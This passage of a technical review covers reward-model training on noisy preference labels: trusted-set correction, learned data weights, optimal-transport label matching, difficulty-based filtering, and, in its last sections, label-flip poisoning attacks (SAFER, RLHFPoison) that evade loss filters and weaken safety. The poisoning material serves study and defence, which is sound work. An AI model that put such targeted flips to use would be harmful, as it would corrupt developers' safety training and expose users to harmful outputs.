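For the experiments, the researchers turned ratings into good and bad labels, using helpfulness in HelpSteer, the overall score in UltraFeedback and the severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They set aside 5% of the training data as trusted labels and flipped some of the rest, with a probability that varied between responses. The trusted set is roughly 1,400 labels for HelpSteer and 5,900 for PKU-SafeRLHF, based on the dataset sizes in Pan and colleagues' earlier paper on optimal transport. The table shows R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that the model's predictions explain. Always predicting the average gives an R² of 0.

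| Method | Trusted labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Co-teaching | no | 0.006 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | yes | 0.062 | 0.423 | 0.716 |
| TrainRef | yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Meta-Weight-Net, which uses trusted labels to learn example weights, did only slightly better than co-teaching, which uses no trusted labels, so how a method uses the labels matters a lot. CleanRM scored 0.013 to 0.052 higher than TrainRef, the strongest competing method. With four other language models on PKU-SafeRLHF, the difference was 0.010 to 0.017.

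Replacing the separate error rates with a single rate for the whole dataset lowered R² on HelpSteer from 0.343 to 0.100, though the experiment favoured separate rates because the flips varied by design. Keeping the separate rates but replacing the unbiased loss with the noisy-label likelihood lowered R² on all three datasets, to 0.232 on HelpSteer.

The method needs fewer trusted labels than the main experiment used. On UltraFeedback, the benefit levelled off at about 60% of the trusted set, or 3% of the training data. With a fifth of the trusted set and 20% of labels flipped, R² still exceeded 0.47.

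### Weights learned from a target set

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) measures directly whether a comparison helps training, without using error rates. The method is for explicit reward models trained on real comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. It gives each comparison a weight wᵢ and looks for the weights for which the trained model has the lowest loss L′ on a small, high-quality target set.

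A single training step shows how this works. If the step moves the parameters by −α Σ wᵢ∇ℓᵢ, where α is the step size, the derivative of the target loss with respect to wᵢ is

−α ∇L′ · ∇ℓᵢ.

Raising a comparison's weight lowers the target loss if the comparison's gradient points in a similar direction to the target set's gradient. Flipping the label reverses the direction of the comparison's gradient, so a comparison that would have gained weight with the correct label loses weight instead.

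Driss and colleagues found that adjusting the weights based on their effect one step ahead worked much worse than using their effect over a longer stretch of training, usually a tenth of a run. They start with every weight at 1, train for one stretch, adjust the weights and continue. At the end of the run, they reset the model but keep the weights. The method was worth the computation, compared with simpler ways of selecting data, only after about four complete runs.

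The main training set contained 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a website where people vote on answers from competing language models. One target set covered science, mathematics and coding. Its labels came from qualified annotators or checks of mathematical correctness. Ordinary training of a 500-million-parameter Qwen model gave a test loss of 0.663 in this domain, barely better than the 0.693 from always predicting 50/50. Learned weights lowered the loss to 0.557, which means the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct label rose from 51.5% to 57.3%.

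Much of this gain probably comes from adapting to the subject rather than from removing wrong labels. Driss and colleagues tested corruption more directly by adding 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. Their weights fell during training, and the method almost always repaired the damage on a target set of expert prompts. But on the science target, the method's lead over the best selection method was 0.028 with the bot data and 0.025 without it, so resistance to bots explains little of that lead.

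The method could also use labels from an AI judge. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the Arena users on 68% of comparisons. Under ordinary training, adding 110,000 of its labels to 45,000 human ones didn't improve on the human labels alone, but the mixture did best when trained with learned weights.

A trusted set can be small if it only guides the weighting of the training data. Driss and colleagues split a set of science comparisons between guiding the weights and ordinary training, alongside 33,000 Arena comparisons. At every set size they tried, up to 6,796, test loss was lowest when 250 comparisons guided the weights and the rest were used for training. They also prove, for a simplified linear regression in which half of the training labels are biased, that four trusted examples can be enough to find a good training subset in a sufficiently large dataset. The trusted examples are only used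 to choose between candidate models, which takes less information than training one. The proof assumes a search through every possible subset, which is impossible in practice.

With one weight per comparison, the method can overfit the target set. When 3,000 expert comparisons guided all 155,577 weights, the first few adjustments lowered the test loss, but later ones lowered only the target loss. A rule that computes the weight from text embeddings has 4,609 parameters and did about as well on the science target. It also works on new comparisons. A rule learned with the small model improved reward models of up to 7 billion parameters.

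Clean labels don't always add much. In a DPO experiment, Qu and colleagues trained a small network to weight each comparison using the implicit rewards of its two responses. In one version, they adjusted the network to lower the loss on clean comparisons. In the other, they translated each prompt into Chinese and back and rewarded the network when the policy's preference stayed the same. With 20% of the labels flipped, the version without clean labels had a win rate against ordinary DPO of 61.6% on TL;DR and 65.1% on HH-RLHF, compared with 52.8% and 58.9% for the version with them. With 30% or 40% flipped, the versions differed by less than two points, which is within the random error of 800 judged answers. Qu and colleagues suggest that their clean set may not have represented the data well. But consistency cannot replace outside information, because a policy that has learned a flipped preference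 can show it just as strongly after the prompt changes.

### How a trusted set can mislead

Errors in the trusted set limit what these methods can correct. Suppose 20% of ordinary labels and 10% of trusted ones are wrong at random. Matching the two sets then gives an estimated flip rate of 12.5%. For a preference that everyone shares, the true probability is 1. A model predicts 0.8 without correction and 0.9 when corrected at this rate, so the corrected model still has the trusted set's 10% error rate. In data weighting, when margins are near zero, 10% random errors in the target set shrink its average gradient by a fifth but don't change its direction.

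Systematic errors are more dangerous because they change the direction. If 250 comparisons determine the weights of 33,000, anyone who alters them has a lot of control over the reward model. A narrow target set can have a similar effect even if all its labels are correct. For example, a set of science questions gives no reason to keep comparisons about tone or refusals. Driss and colleagues measured the benefit only in the domains they had targeted.

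A developer can also use a narrow validation set on purpose. Min and colleagues, who used influence functions to find biased labels, built one set of 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was short, and another of 171 in which it was free of flattery. They stress that the choice of validation set determines which errors the method finds. A set that always favours short answers may also lead the method to flag comparisons in which a long answer was correctly labelled as better. When people checked 100 comparisons that the method had flagged in the original HH-RLHF data, they judged 47 to be mislabelled, so automatically removing everything flagged would have discarded many correct labels.

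CleanRM also cannot undo an attack that reverses all the labels on one subject, even with a perfect trusted set, because both error rates are then 1 and the method requires their sum to be below 1. If the trusted set left out that subject, the network would have to estimate the subject's error rates from other subjects.

### SelectiveRM: leaving labels unmatched

SelectiveRM uses no trusted labels. Pan and colleagues presented it at the ICML 2026 conference as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Feedback*. Its outside information is a frozen encoder that measures how similar two responses are, on the assumption that similar responses should have similar labels. The encoder in the main experiments was an existing reward model, so its features already contained information about preferences. Each training step works as follows:

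1. Encode every response in the batch and predict its label with the current reward model.
2. For every pair of responses i and j, calculate a cost: the squared distance between their encodings plus the loss of j's prediction against i's label.
3. Find the cheapest transport plan from the observed labels to the predictions, moving only a fraction κ of the total mass.
4. Train the reward model on the matched labels and predictions, weighted by the mass moved between them.

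Pan and colleagues call the total cost at κ = 1 the joint consistency discrepancy. Ordinary training corresponds to the plan that matches every label to the prediction for its own response. The minimum-cost plan can instead match a label to the prediction for a similar response, but it still has to match every label, including the flipped ones. With κ = 0.8, the plan can leave the highest-cost fifth of the mass unmatched, and those labels don't affect that training step.

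If all responses are far apart, the optimal plan matches each label to its own response. SelectiveRM then keeps the fraction κ with the lowest loss, which is exactly trimming. The two methods differ only when responses are close together. Suppose two similar responses, A and B, both have flipped labels. A is good and has a prediction of 0.9 but a label of 0, while B is bad and has a prediction of 0.1 but a label of 1. Matching each label to its own response gives a loss of 2.30 per response. Exchanging the labels gives 0.11 plus the squared distance between A and B, so the plan exchanges them if the squared distance is below 2.2. Training then pushes both predictions in the right direction.

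The same exchange can reinforce a mistake. If the labels are correct but the model has the two responses reversed, the costs are identical, and training pushes the predictions further in the wrong direction. This could easily happen when two answers to the same prompt are in the same batch, because they are often similar.

Pan and colleagues prove that the transport cost plus a noise term is an upper bound on the clean loss for the labels that the transport plan keeps. The bound does not cover responses whose labels the plan drops. The proof also assumes that the loss is bounded and satisfies the triangle inequality, but the cross-entropy loss used in the experiments has neither property.

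### The SelectiveRM benchmark

Pan and colleagues used the same three datasets as the later CleanRM experiments. They flipped 20% of the good labels and 20% of the bad labels in the training and validation data, but left the test labels clean. All methods trained a small network on the frozen encodings. The table shows R² for some of these methods.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
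|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Noisy-label likelihood | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| Co-teaching | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| CSGN | 0.222 | 0.436 | 0.738 |
| ILDE | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

CSGN models how the noise arises, and ILDE smooths the labels. The classical methods, including co-teaching, did only slightly better than ordinary training. SelectiveRM did best on all three datasets, but its lead over ILDE on UltraFeedback was just 0.005.

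The paper argues that error rates vary between responses, yet its main test flips labels at a uniform rate. The CleanRM experiments use varying rates. In them, SelectiveRM scored 0.286, 0.458 and 0.769, nearly as well as TrainRef, without any trusted labels.

R² measures how close a model's predictions are to the labels, not how well it ranks responses. Under 20% random flips, an ordinary model that had learned the noisy data perfectly would predict 0.8 for every good response and 0.2 for every bad one. It would rank every good response above every bad one, but the reported errors imply that its R² would be only about 0.56 on HelpSteer, 0.80 on UltraFeedback and 0.84 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Some of the gains in the table may therefore come from more confident predictions rather than better rankings. The errors also imply that about nine in ten HelpSteer test responses have the same label. If the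 training labels are similarly unbalanced, then after 20% flips the rarer label would be wrong about 18 times for every 8 times it is right, which may explain the low scores on this dataset.

Allowing unmatched labels raised R² from 0.259 to 0.308 on HelpSteer and from 0.710 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The paper also reports R² of 0.279 and 0.751 for a version without the distance between responses. As described, that version would use only the number of good and bad labels in each batch, not which response each label belongs to, so it should have learned very little. The implementation probably differs from the description, which makes it hard to tell how much the distances contribute.

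SelectiveRM worked best with κ close to the share of correct labels. Pan and colleagues set κ with Cleanlab, a software library that flags suspicious labels, which brings back some of the circularity. Cleanlab flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. These figures are poor estimates of the flip rate. The HH-RLHF count covers 321,600 labels, twice the number of comparisons, so the researchers apparently labelled every preferred response good and every rejected one bad, even though the better of two responses can still be bad.

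The same difference limits what both benchmarks show about natural comparisons. Their binary labels come from applying a threshold to ratings (the SelectiveRM paper gives the threshold as the mean in one place and the median in another), so a flip changes the label of one response. In a comparison, a flip swaps the preferred and rejected responses to the same prompt, and both responses may be good. CleanRM's corrected loss has a direct counterpart for comparisons, but its transport step would need a measure of similarity between pairs, and Pan and colleagues leave this extension to future work.

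## Hard comparisons mistaken for wrong ones

Trimming, small-loss selection and many reweighting rules treat a strongly negative margin as a sign of a wrong label, but hard comparisons have negative margins too. Suppose a reward model scores a correct answer 2 points above a false one, and someone swaps the label, so the margin is −2. Suppose the same model has learned to favour long answers and scores a rambling answer 2 points above a short, better one. The correct label for that pair also has a margin of −2. Both comparisons have a loss of 2.13 and a gradient weight of 0.88, so no rule based on loss alone can treat them differently. If someone swaps the label on the second pair, its margin becomes +2 and the wrong label looks like an easy, correct one.

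Hard comparisons are easy to identify when the answers can be checked. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) sampled several answers to each question in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and scored them with a reward model. A noticeable fraction of the correct answers scored lower than wrong answers to the same question. In such a pair, a label that prefers the correct answer is right but has a negative margin.

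Which comparisons look hard also depends on how corrupted the data are. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports on explicit reward models trained on HH-RLHF with randomly swapped labels. The average margin halved when 16% of labels were swapped for a DeBERTa model and when 33% were swapped for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. A loss threshold chosen on clean data will therefore not suit corrupted data. The models also relied more on length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, at which point the labels as a whole carried no information. As corruption rises, correct labels that favour short answers probably become more likely to look wrong.

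### How many discarded comparisons are correct

In the collaborative models that Zhang and colleagues trained with 40% of labels flipped, 83% of the highest-loss 40% of comparisons had flipped labels. Out of every 100 comparisons, the 40 with the highest loss therefore included about 33 of the 40 flipped labels and 7 of the 60 correct ones, for a hit rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of about 11%.

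Few real datasets have 40% wrong labels. The next table is a hypothetical illustration that keeps the same hit and false-alarm rates and changes only the share of flipped labels.

| Flips in the data | Comparisons flagged | Flagged comparisons that are flips |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 83% |
| 20% | 26% | 65% |
| 10% | 19% | 45% |
| 5% | 15% | 28% |
| 1% | 12% | 7% |

If 5% of comparisons are flipped, a developer who removed everything flagged would discard about 11 correct comparisons for every 4 flipped ones. The false-alarm rate matters far more when flips are rare than when they are common, because correct labels then far outnumber flipped ones.

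The real rates would change with the corruption rate. A model trained on cleaner data should misjudge fewer correct labels, and a developer who expected 5% flips would probably remove only the worst 5%. If the margins of flips and correct labels both followed normal distributions with equal spread, and their means were as far apart as the two rates imply, about 57% of the worst 5% would be flips, and 43% of all flips would stay in the data. The 83% includes only flips that the researchers added, so some of the remaining 17% may be natural errors.

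Zhang and colleagues also sorted HH-RLHF comparisons by their average loss during training and called the half with the highest loss "non-robust". In one of these comparisons, the response labelled as better gives instructions for stealing a neighbour's jewellery, while the other response is a refusal. Most developers would want to remove this comparison. But a cutoff at the median puts half of the data in this group even if every label is correct.

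### The case for removing difficult comparisons

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that comparisons can be harmful even when their labels are right, because some exceed what the model can learn. They worked with DPO and call a comparison difficult if it has a high loss, whether or not its label is correct. Their method, Selective DPO, has four steps:

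1. Split the data at random into two halves and train one model on each.
2. Use each model to compute the loss on the half that it did not see.
3. Repeat with two more random splits and average the three losses for each comparison.
4. Train the final policy on the comparisons with the lowest average loss, easiest first.

Ranking each comparison with models that were not trained on it improves on most of the filters described earlier, because those models cannot have memorised its label. The ranking was also stable. Gao and colleagues tracked 300 test comparisons through 40 training runs, using four language models and ten subsets of the data for each, and the models learned the comparisons in much the same order every time.

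On UltraFeedback, training on the easiest half raised the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.5% to 28.9% for a Mistral-7B model and from 15.5% to 25.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These are the paper's advertised gains of 9 to 16 points. Adjusting for response length reduces them to 12.0 and 6.7 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours long responses. The DPO baselines come from an earlier publication, so other differences in training may also contribute. In the researchers' own runs, however, adding the difficult comparisons also lowered the win rate, by an average of 9.4% across four models. Shuffling the easy comparisons made little difference, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult ones.

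To test whether wrong labels were the cause, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of the comparisons and trained again. Performance still dropped when training reached these comparisons. Most of the original labels were therefore probably right, because if more than half had been wrong, reversing them would have left fewer errors and should have helped.

The test cannot rule out wrong labels, or even show that they did little harm. Suppose 150 of 1,000 labels are wrong, all among the hardest 400 comparisons. Reversing those 400 labels would correct 150 but make the other 250 wrong, while removing the 400 comparisons would eliminate every error. Removal would therefore improve the data and reversal would make it worse, even if wrong labels were the only problem. Gao and colleagues also ran the test on a small, carefully curated dataset from Argilla, a data-labelling company.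 Difficult comparisons did less damage there than in UltraFeedback, which is known to contain wrong labels.

Reversing only the suspicious labels is a better test. When the researchers used a separate reward model to find and reverse these labels in UltraFeedback, the raw win rates rose by only 0.6 and 0.4 points. This supports their view that label errors are not the main cause, provided the reward model found most of the errors.

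Results from models of different sizes also suggest that some discarded comparisons are hard rather than wrong. With Qwen models on the Argilla data, the best share of comparisons to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 71% for one with 7 billion and 81% for one with 14 billion. Each figure is the peak of a curve fitted to ten runs. A wrong label is wrong for a model of any size, so comparisons that hurt a small model but help a large one are probably correctly labelled. However, a larger model may also rank the wrong labels more accurately, and so need to discard fewer comparisons to remove them.

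Gao and colleagues read nine of the Argilla comparisons, three at each of three difficulty levels. The easiest three had clear labels. The three near the cutoff had correct labels but needed particular skills, such as adding two very large numbers or translating from Japanese to Filipino. Two of the three hardest looked mislabelled. Nine examples are too few for an estimate, but they suggest that the first comparisons a filter removes are often errors, while those removed near the cutoff are often correct.

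Losing those skills seems to have a cost. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent, after training on UltraFeedback.

| Model | DPO on all comparisons | DPO on the easiest half |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.4 | 43.7 |

All four models did worse, and Mistral's score fell by half. Keeping 60% of the comparisons instead of 50% brought its score back to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the drop to formatting, because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the test did not accept.

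### The case for keeping them

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They compute the difference between the implicit rewards that an existing DPO model gives to the preferred and rejected responses, and keep only the tenth of a dataset with the smallest gaps. When the gap is small, the DPO model barely distinguishes the responses, so the comparison has a large gradient weight.

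The test used explicit reward models with 2 billion parameters and measured the gaps with a separate DPO model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows RewardBench scores after training on Skywork-Reward. Chat-Hard is the benchmark's set of chat comparisons with subtle or misleading differences.

| Training data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 0.860 | 0.689 | 0.801 | 0.835 | 0.781 |
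| Random 10% | 0.866 | 0.643 | 0.778 | 0.634 | 0.719 |
| 10% with the smallest gaps | 0.880 | 0.779 | 0.845 | 0.614 | 0.759 |

Training on the comparisons with the smallest gaps raised the Chat-Hard score from 0.689 to 0.779 but lowered the reasoning score from 0.835 to 0.614. Reasoning fell almost as far with a random tenth of the data, so most of that loss came from having fewer comparisons. The random tenth also lowered the Chat-Hard score, so the gain there came from which comparisons were selected.

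The method beat random selection in total score on all four datasets tested, but training on the full dataset scored higher still on three of them. Qi and colleagues say that their subset beat the full data in over 67.5% of cases, but their reward-model table shows it doing so in 11 of 20. On RLHFlow, selecting the comparisons with the smallest gaps lowered the reasoning score to 0.699, compared with 0.756 for a random tenth of the data and 0.772 for all of it.

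Harder data sometimes helped more. On SHP, keeping only the 15% of comparisons with the smallest gaps gave the highest Chat-Hard score, 0.645, compared with 0.604 for the full dataset. Keeping only 5% lowered the score to 0.587, probably because that left too little data.

The method could be dangerous with corrupted data. Qi and colleagues rank comparisons by signed gap, with the most negative first. These are the comparisons where the DPO model most strongly contradicts the label, and a small-loss filter would discard them first. Under the same normal distributions as before, if 5% of a dataset's labels were flipped, about 37% of those in its highest-loss tenth would be flipped. The researchers didn't add flips, so their experiments don't test this risk.

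Qi and colleagues' result on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH-RLHF) is somewhat reassuring, because those data contain many natural errors. Training on the tenth with the smallest gaps gave a RewardBench total of 0.705, compared with 0.680 for a random tenth and 0.711 for all the data. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* reported that the lowest-margin tenth of HH-RLHF was harmful, but its margins came from models trained on the same labels. Qi and colleagues used a model trained on other data, so a comparison may be hard for that model for reasons unrelated to its label. They don't report how many of the selected gaps were negative.

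### Combining two margins

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, use two models to choose which comparisons to train on. A reward model estimates how much better one response is than the other, and the policy's implicit reward shows how well the policy already distinguishes them. The best comparisons should have a large gap under the reward model and a small one under the policy's implicit reward.

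Their first formula subtracts the policy's margin from the reward model's margin. In one comparison, the reward model had labelled a wrong answer as better, with a margin of 6.2. The policy correctly preferred the other answer, which gave it a margin of −5.5. The formula produced a score of 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, so this mislabelled comparison would have been among the first selected. The final formula subtracts absolute values:

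|reward model's margin| − |policy's margin|.

The score is now 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. The next table adds two cases with the same reward-model margin.

| Policy's margin | First formula | Final formula |
|---|---|---|
| −5.5 | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| +5.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The final formula favours comparisons on which the policy has no clear preference. It avoids those on which the policy and the reward model strongly disagree, but it cannot identify which of them is right. If the reward model had been correct and the policy badly mistaken, the score would still have been 0.7, and training would have skipped a comparison that could have corrected the mistake.

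Huang and colleagues selected 40% of the comparisons and used them to train policies with SimPO, a relative of DPO. These policies had higher length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 than policies trained on a random 40%, by 2.5 points for a Llama model and 6.2 points for a Gemma model. GPT-4's judgments also matched more of the labels selected by the final formula than of those selected by the first.

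The reward model supplied all the labels in these data, so the experiment provides little evidence about flips in human data. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of both margins but not their absolute values, so a correct label and its flip get the same score. Random flips would therefore be as common among the selected comparisons as in the full data. A developer with human labels could also check that the reward model's preference agrees with the label, but this would again remove correctly labeled comparisons that the reward model misjudges.

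### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure difficulty with different models. Gao and colleagues use models trained on the other half of the same dataset, so a high loss means a label doesn't fit the pattern in the rest of the data. Qi and colleagues use an outside model, which can have low confidence on a comparison even when its label fits the dataset.

The trained models also have different tasks, since a reward model learns to score responses and DPO trains a model to write them. The 2-billion-parameter reward model's Chat-Hard score rose despite comparisons that are hard for a model four times its size, which suggests that limited ability isn't the whole explanation. Scoring a good response may be easier to learn than writing one, but neither study tests this.

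Qi and colleagues include a baseline that they attribute to Gao and colleagues. It scored 0.731 on Skywork-Reward, below their own method's 0.759, but the comparison isn't fair. They describe the baseline as selecting by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, which isn't how Selective DPO works, and they kept 10% of the data, while Gao and colleagues kept half or more.

The choice of test also matters, because AlpacaEval measures general conversation quality, which a policy can learn from clear, common examples, while Chat-Hard measures subtle distinctions, which clear examples rarely teach. The collaborative models' results on Skywork-Reward with 40% flips are consistent with this. They scored 4.8 points lower on Chat-Hard than models trained the ordinary way, despite their higher overall score. With 20% flips or none, the differences on Chat-Hard were small and went in both directions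 across the three training sets.

Finally, flipped labels make hard comparisons riskier to keep, so one compromise is to train on comparisons of medium difficulty. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a reward model that writes out its judgements, so it can judge the same pair several times and reach different verdicts. The researchers first trained it on 50,000 comparisons, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 others that it had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. This excludes easy pairs with flipped labels, because the model's verdict would almost always disagree with the label. But flipping a label turns two correct judgements into six and six into two, so a medium pair is still selected if its label is flipped. If flips are random, the selected data have the same corruption rate as the whole dataset, whereas keeping the comparisons with the lowest losses reduces that rate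 and keeping those with the highest increases it.

A comparison can also be hard because the two responses are almost equally good, and losing such near-ties should do less harm than losing clear preferences that the model misjudges. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason by bounding how much true reward a system loses when it picks the response that an estimated reward model scores highest. If E is the squared error of the estimated rewards, this lost reward is at most a constant times E^(1/3) in general. When people clearly prefer the best response for most prompts, the exponent rises towards 1, because small scoring errors rarely change which response ranks first. For E = 0.01, ignoring the constants, the bound falls from 0.22 towards 0.01.

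However, the theorem concerns how clear people's preferences are across all prompts. Deleting near-ties from a training file doesn't make those preferences clearer, so the theorem doesn't support filtering.

### When filtering loses most

The most direct evidence is on high removal rates. For DPO, Mistral's GSM8K score fell by half when Gao and colleagues removed 50% of the comparisons, but by less than two points when they removed 40%. For explicit reward models, Qi and colleagues found that keeping only a random tenth of Skywork-Reward lowered the reasoning score by 20 points. Any filter that removes this much data has to make up for the loss before it gives a net benefit.

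Small models misjudge more correct comparisons, so filters based on their losses discard more useful data. Gao and colleagues tested this only for DPO. They found that a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse when they ordered its training data by the losses of a 3-billion-parameter model instead of its own. It is unknown whether the best share of the data to keep also depends on model size for explicit reward models.

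A filter can mistake comparisons on rare topics for wrong ones because the model sees too few examples to learn their pattern. If the model misjudges 800 of a topic's 2,000 comparisons, a filter that removes 20,000 of the dataset's 100,000 comparisons could remove all 800, leaving even fewer examples of that topic for the next round. This is an inference, but a study of larger categories supports part of it.

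Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) merged five public DPO datasets in *When Data Is the Algorithm* and kept comparisons with well-written prompts, a highly scored preferred response and a label that agreed with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, the reward model agreed with only 70 to 80% of the labels. Reasoning tasks made up 5.8% of the filtered mixture, compared with 19.0% of the largest source dataset, and the share of questions seeking information was 28.5%, compared with 48.6%.

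Policies trained on the filtered mixture scored higher on average than those trained on that source dataset, but did worse on coding and on following precise instructions. The researchers then relaxed some of the criteria and added 17,000 maths and coding comparisons, followed by 3,000 on reasoning and information. The policies now did better on coding and instructions as well. The added maths and coding pairs still had to agree with the reward model, so the improvement doesn't show that rejected labels were correct. The published task shares also don't fit the description, because the shares of maths and coding fall after the researchers add more of both. The result supports checking the balance of topics more than it supports any particular mixture.

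Direct evidence is scarcest when corruption is low. The arithmetic above implies that most discarded comparisons will be correct when flips are rare, but losing them need not lower the overall score. The collaborative models did better than ordinary ones even without added flips, despite discarding 20% of each batch. Yang and colleagues found a clearer drawback for DPO, where trimming clean data by potential influence moved the policy away from the one trained on all the data. No study has varied the flip rate between 0 and 10% in an explicit reward model and counted how many correct comparisons a filter removes.

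### Checking the discarded comparisons

A developer can measure a filter's precision by having people relabel a random sample of the discarded comparisons without seeing the original labels. If 56 of 200 discarded labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 28%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points, and most of the discarded comparisons would be worth keeping. A second sample, drawn from the retained data, shows whether discarded labels are wrong more often than retained ones. Separate samples for each topic can show whether the filter mainly removes comparisons about one subject.

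Relabelling everything a filter flags may also be affordable. In the illustration with 5% flips, the filter would flag about 14,900 of 100,000 comparisons. Checking them all would recover about 10,800 correct ones and identify about 4,100 flips, which the developer could reverse instead of discarding.

A language model may not be able to do this work, because the comparisons that one model misjudges are often hard for others too. *VA-Judger* (2026), which concerns generated video with sound, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on only 60% of 200 pairs of clips with similar overall quality, not much better than guessing. The researchers therefore had people label all 9,146 such pairs. If those labels were right, Gemini would have marked about 40% of them as errors.

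Reading individual comparisons can explain why a method rates their labels as probably wrong. Cao and colleagues examined a label that their DPO variant gave a 3.7% probability of being correct. The prompt asked for only a single number from 1 to 14. The response marked as better began with the right number but continued with a long series of unrelated problems and wrong answers. The low probability was justified, but the researchers chose this example themselves, so it cannot show how often the method is right.

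One dataset used for *RightDiff* contains pairs of computer programs, one of which has a deliberately inserted bug. The label is correct by construction, so a high loss shows that the model has something to learn. Developers can exempt such comparisons and maths problems with known answers from filtering.

The test data need the same care. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* kept only pairs in its GSM8K test set where the reward model scored the correct answer at least 2 points above the wrong one, to avoid pairs on which the model contradicted the known answer. If a developer filtered a new reward model's test data this way, the test would leave out many of the hard comparisons and could not show whether removing them from training had done any harm.

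## Poisoned comparisons with ordinary losses

A loss-based filter can flag hard comparisons as wrong even when their labels are correct. It can also miss wrong labels, because some of them have ordinary losses. The table shows how the loss after a label flip depends on the gap between the two responses' scores. It assumes a reward model that was trained on clean data and scores the truly better response higher.

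| Score gap | Loss with the correct label | Loss after a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

A filter that removes the highest losses would easily catch the first flip. The last flip has a loss of only 0.80, so the filter would first discard a correctly labeled pair that the model gets wrong by 2 points, which has a loss of 2.13. Yet all three flips change the gradient weight by the same amount.

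Random flips fall on pairs of every kind, including many with wide gaps, where a filter can find them. An attacker can avoid those pairs and choose flips that reinforce one another. Random flips push the model in scattered directions, apart from shrinking score differences in general, so the combined scattered push of K flips grows roughly with √K. If an attacker chooses flips that all push the same way, the combined push grows with K. For 10,000 flips of equal strength, the total is about 100 times the push of one flip when the directions are scattered and 10,000 times when they are the same.

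Which labels are flipped also matters in explicit reward models. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They flipped labels either at random or according to how strongly each pair involved safety-related features that the reward model had learned. The table gives RewardBench scores for the smaller model.

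| Flipped labels | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 5%, random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 0.5%, chosen | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| 5%, chosen | 71.8 | 91.3 |

A developer who tested only chat would not have noticed the attack. The flips reversed labels that clearly favoured safe responses, so a loss filter might have found some of them, but Shi and colleagues did not test one against the attack. When they removed between 2% and 10% of the data by reward gap, with no labels flipped, the smaller model's safety score stayed between 92.2 and 93.0.

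### An early test of a loss filter

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested a filter against label flips that would barely change a clean reward model's loss. They flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF to favour longer answers, trained a LLaMA-7B reward model on the result, and then trained a policy with PPO. To defend against the attack, they removed the 5% of comparisons with the highest training loss and trained again.

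| Measure | Clean labels | Poisoned | Poisoned, then filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers longer than the clean policy's | – | 73.10% | 65.31% |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63.1 | 85.6 | 76.8 |
| Reward model prefers the longer response | 41.52% | 50.17% | 49.45% |
| Reward model's safety accuracy | 69.92% | 68.95% | 69.93% |
| Harmful answers | 7.41% | 9.90% | 11.96% |

The filter removed as many comparisons as the attack had flipped, enough to remove every flip, but most of the flips probably stayed in the data. Filtering removed only about two fifths of the length that the attack had added to the average answer, and it had even less effect on the reward model. The attack had raised by 8.65 points the share of test pairs on which the model preferred the longer response, and the filter lowered that share by only 0.72 points.

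Harmful answers became more common after filtering, even though the reward model's safety accuracy returned to its clean level. The filter may have discarded useful safety comparisons. The clean reward model ranked about 30% of test pairs wrongly, so the training data probably also contained many correctly labelled comparisons with high losses. Removing these could affect the policy's answers without noticeably changing the reward model's average accuracy. Wang and colleagues did not examine the removed comparisons, and they do not report how much results varied between training runs, so part of the increase may be chance. They describe the filter as simple, and the result is little evidence about more elaborate methods.

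For comparison, they flipped 5% of the labels at random among pairs in which the shorter answer had won. The resulting policy gave longer answers than the clean policy 57.09% of the time, and 13.65% of its answers were harmful. The chosen flips therefore had more of the intended effect and did less visible damage.

### Altered content with plausible labels

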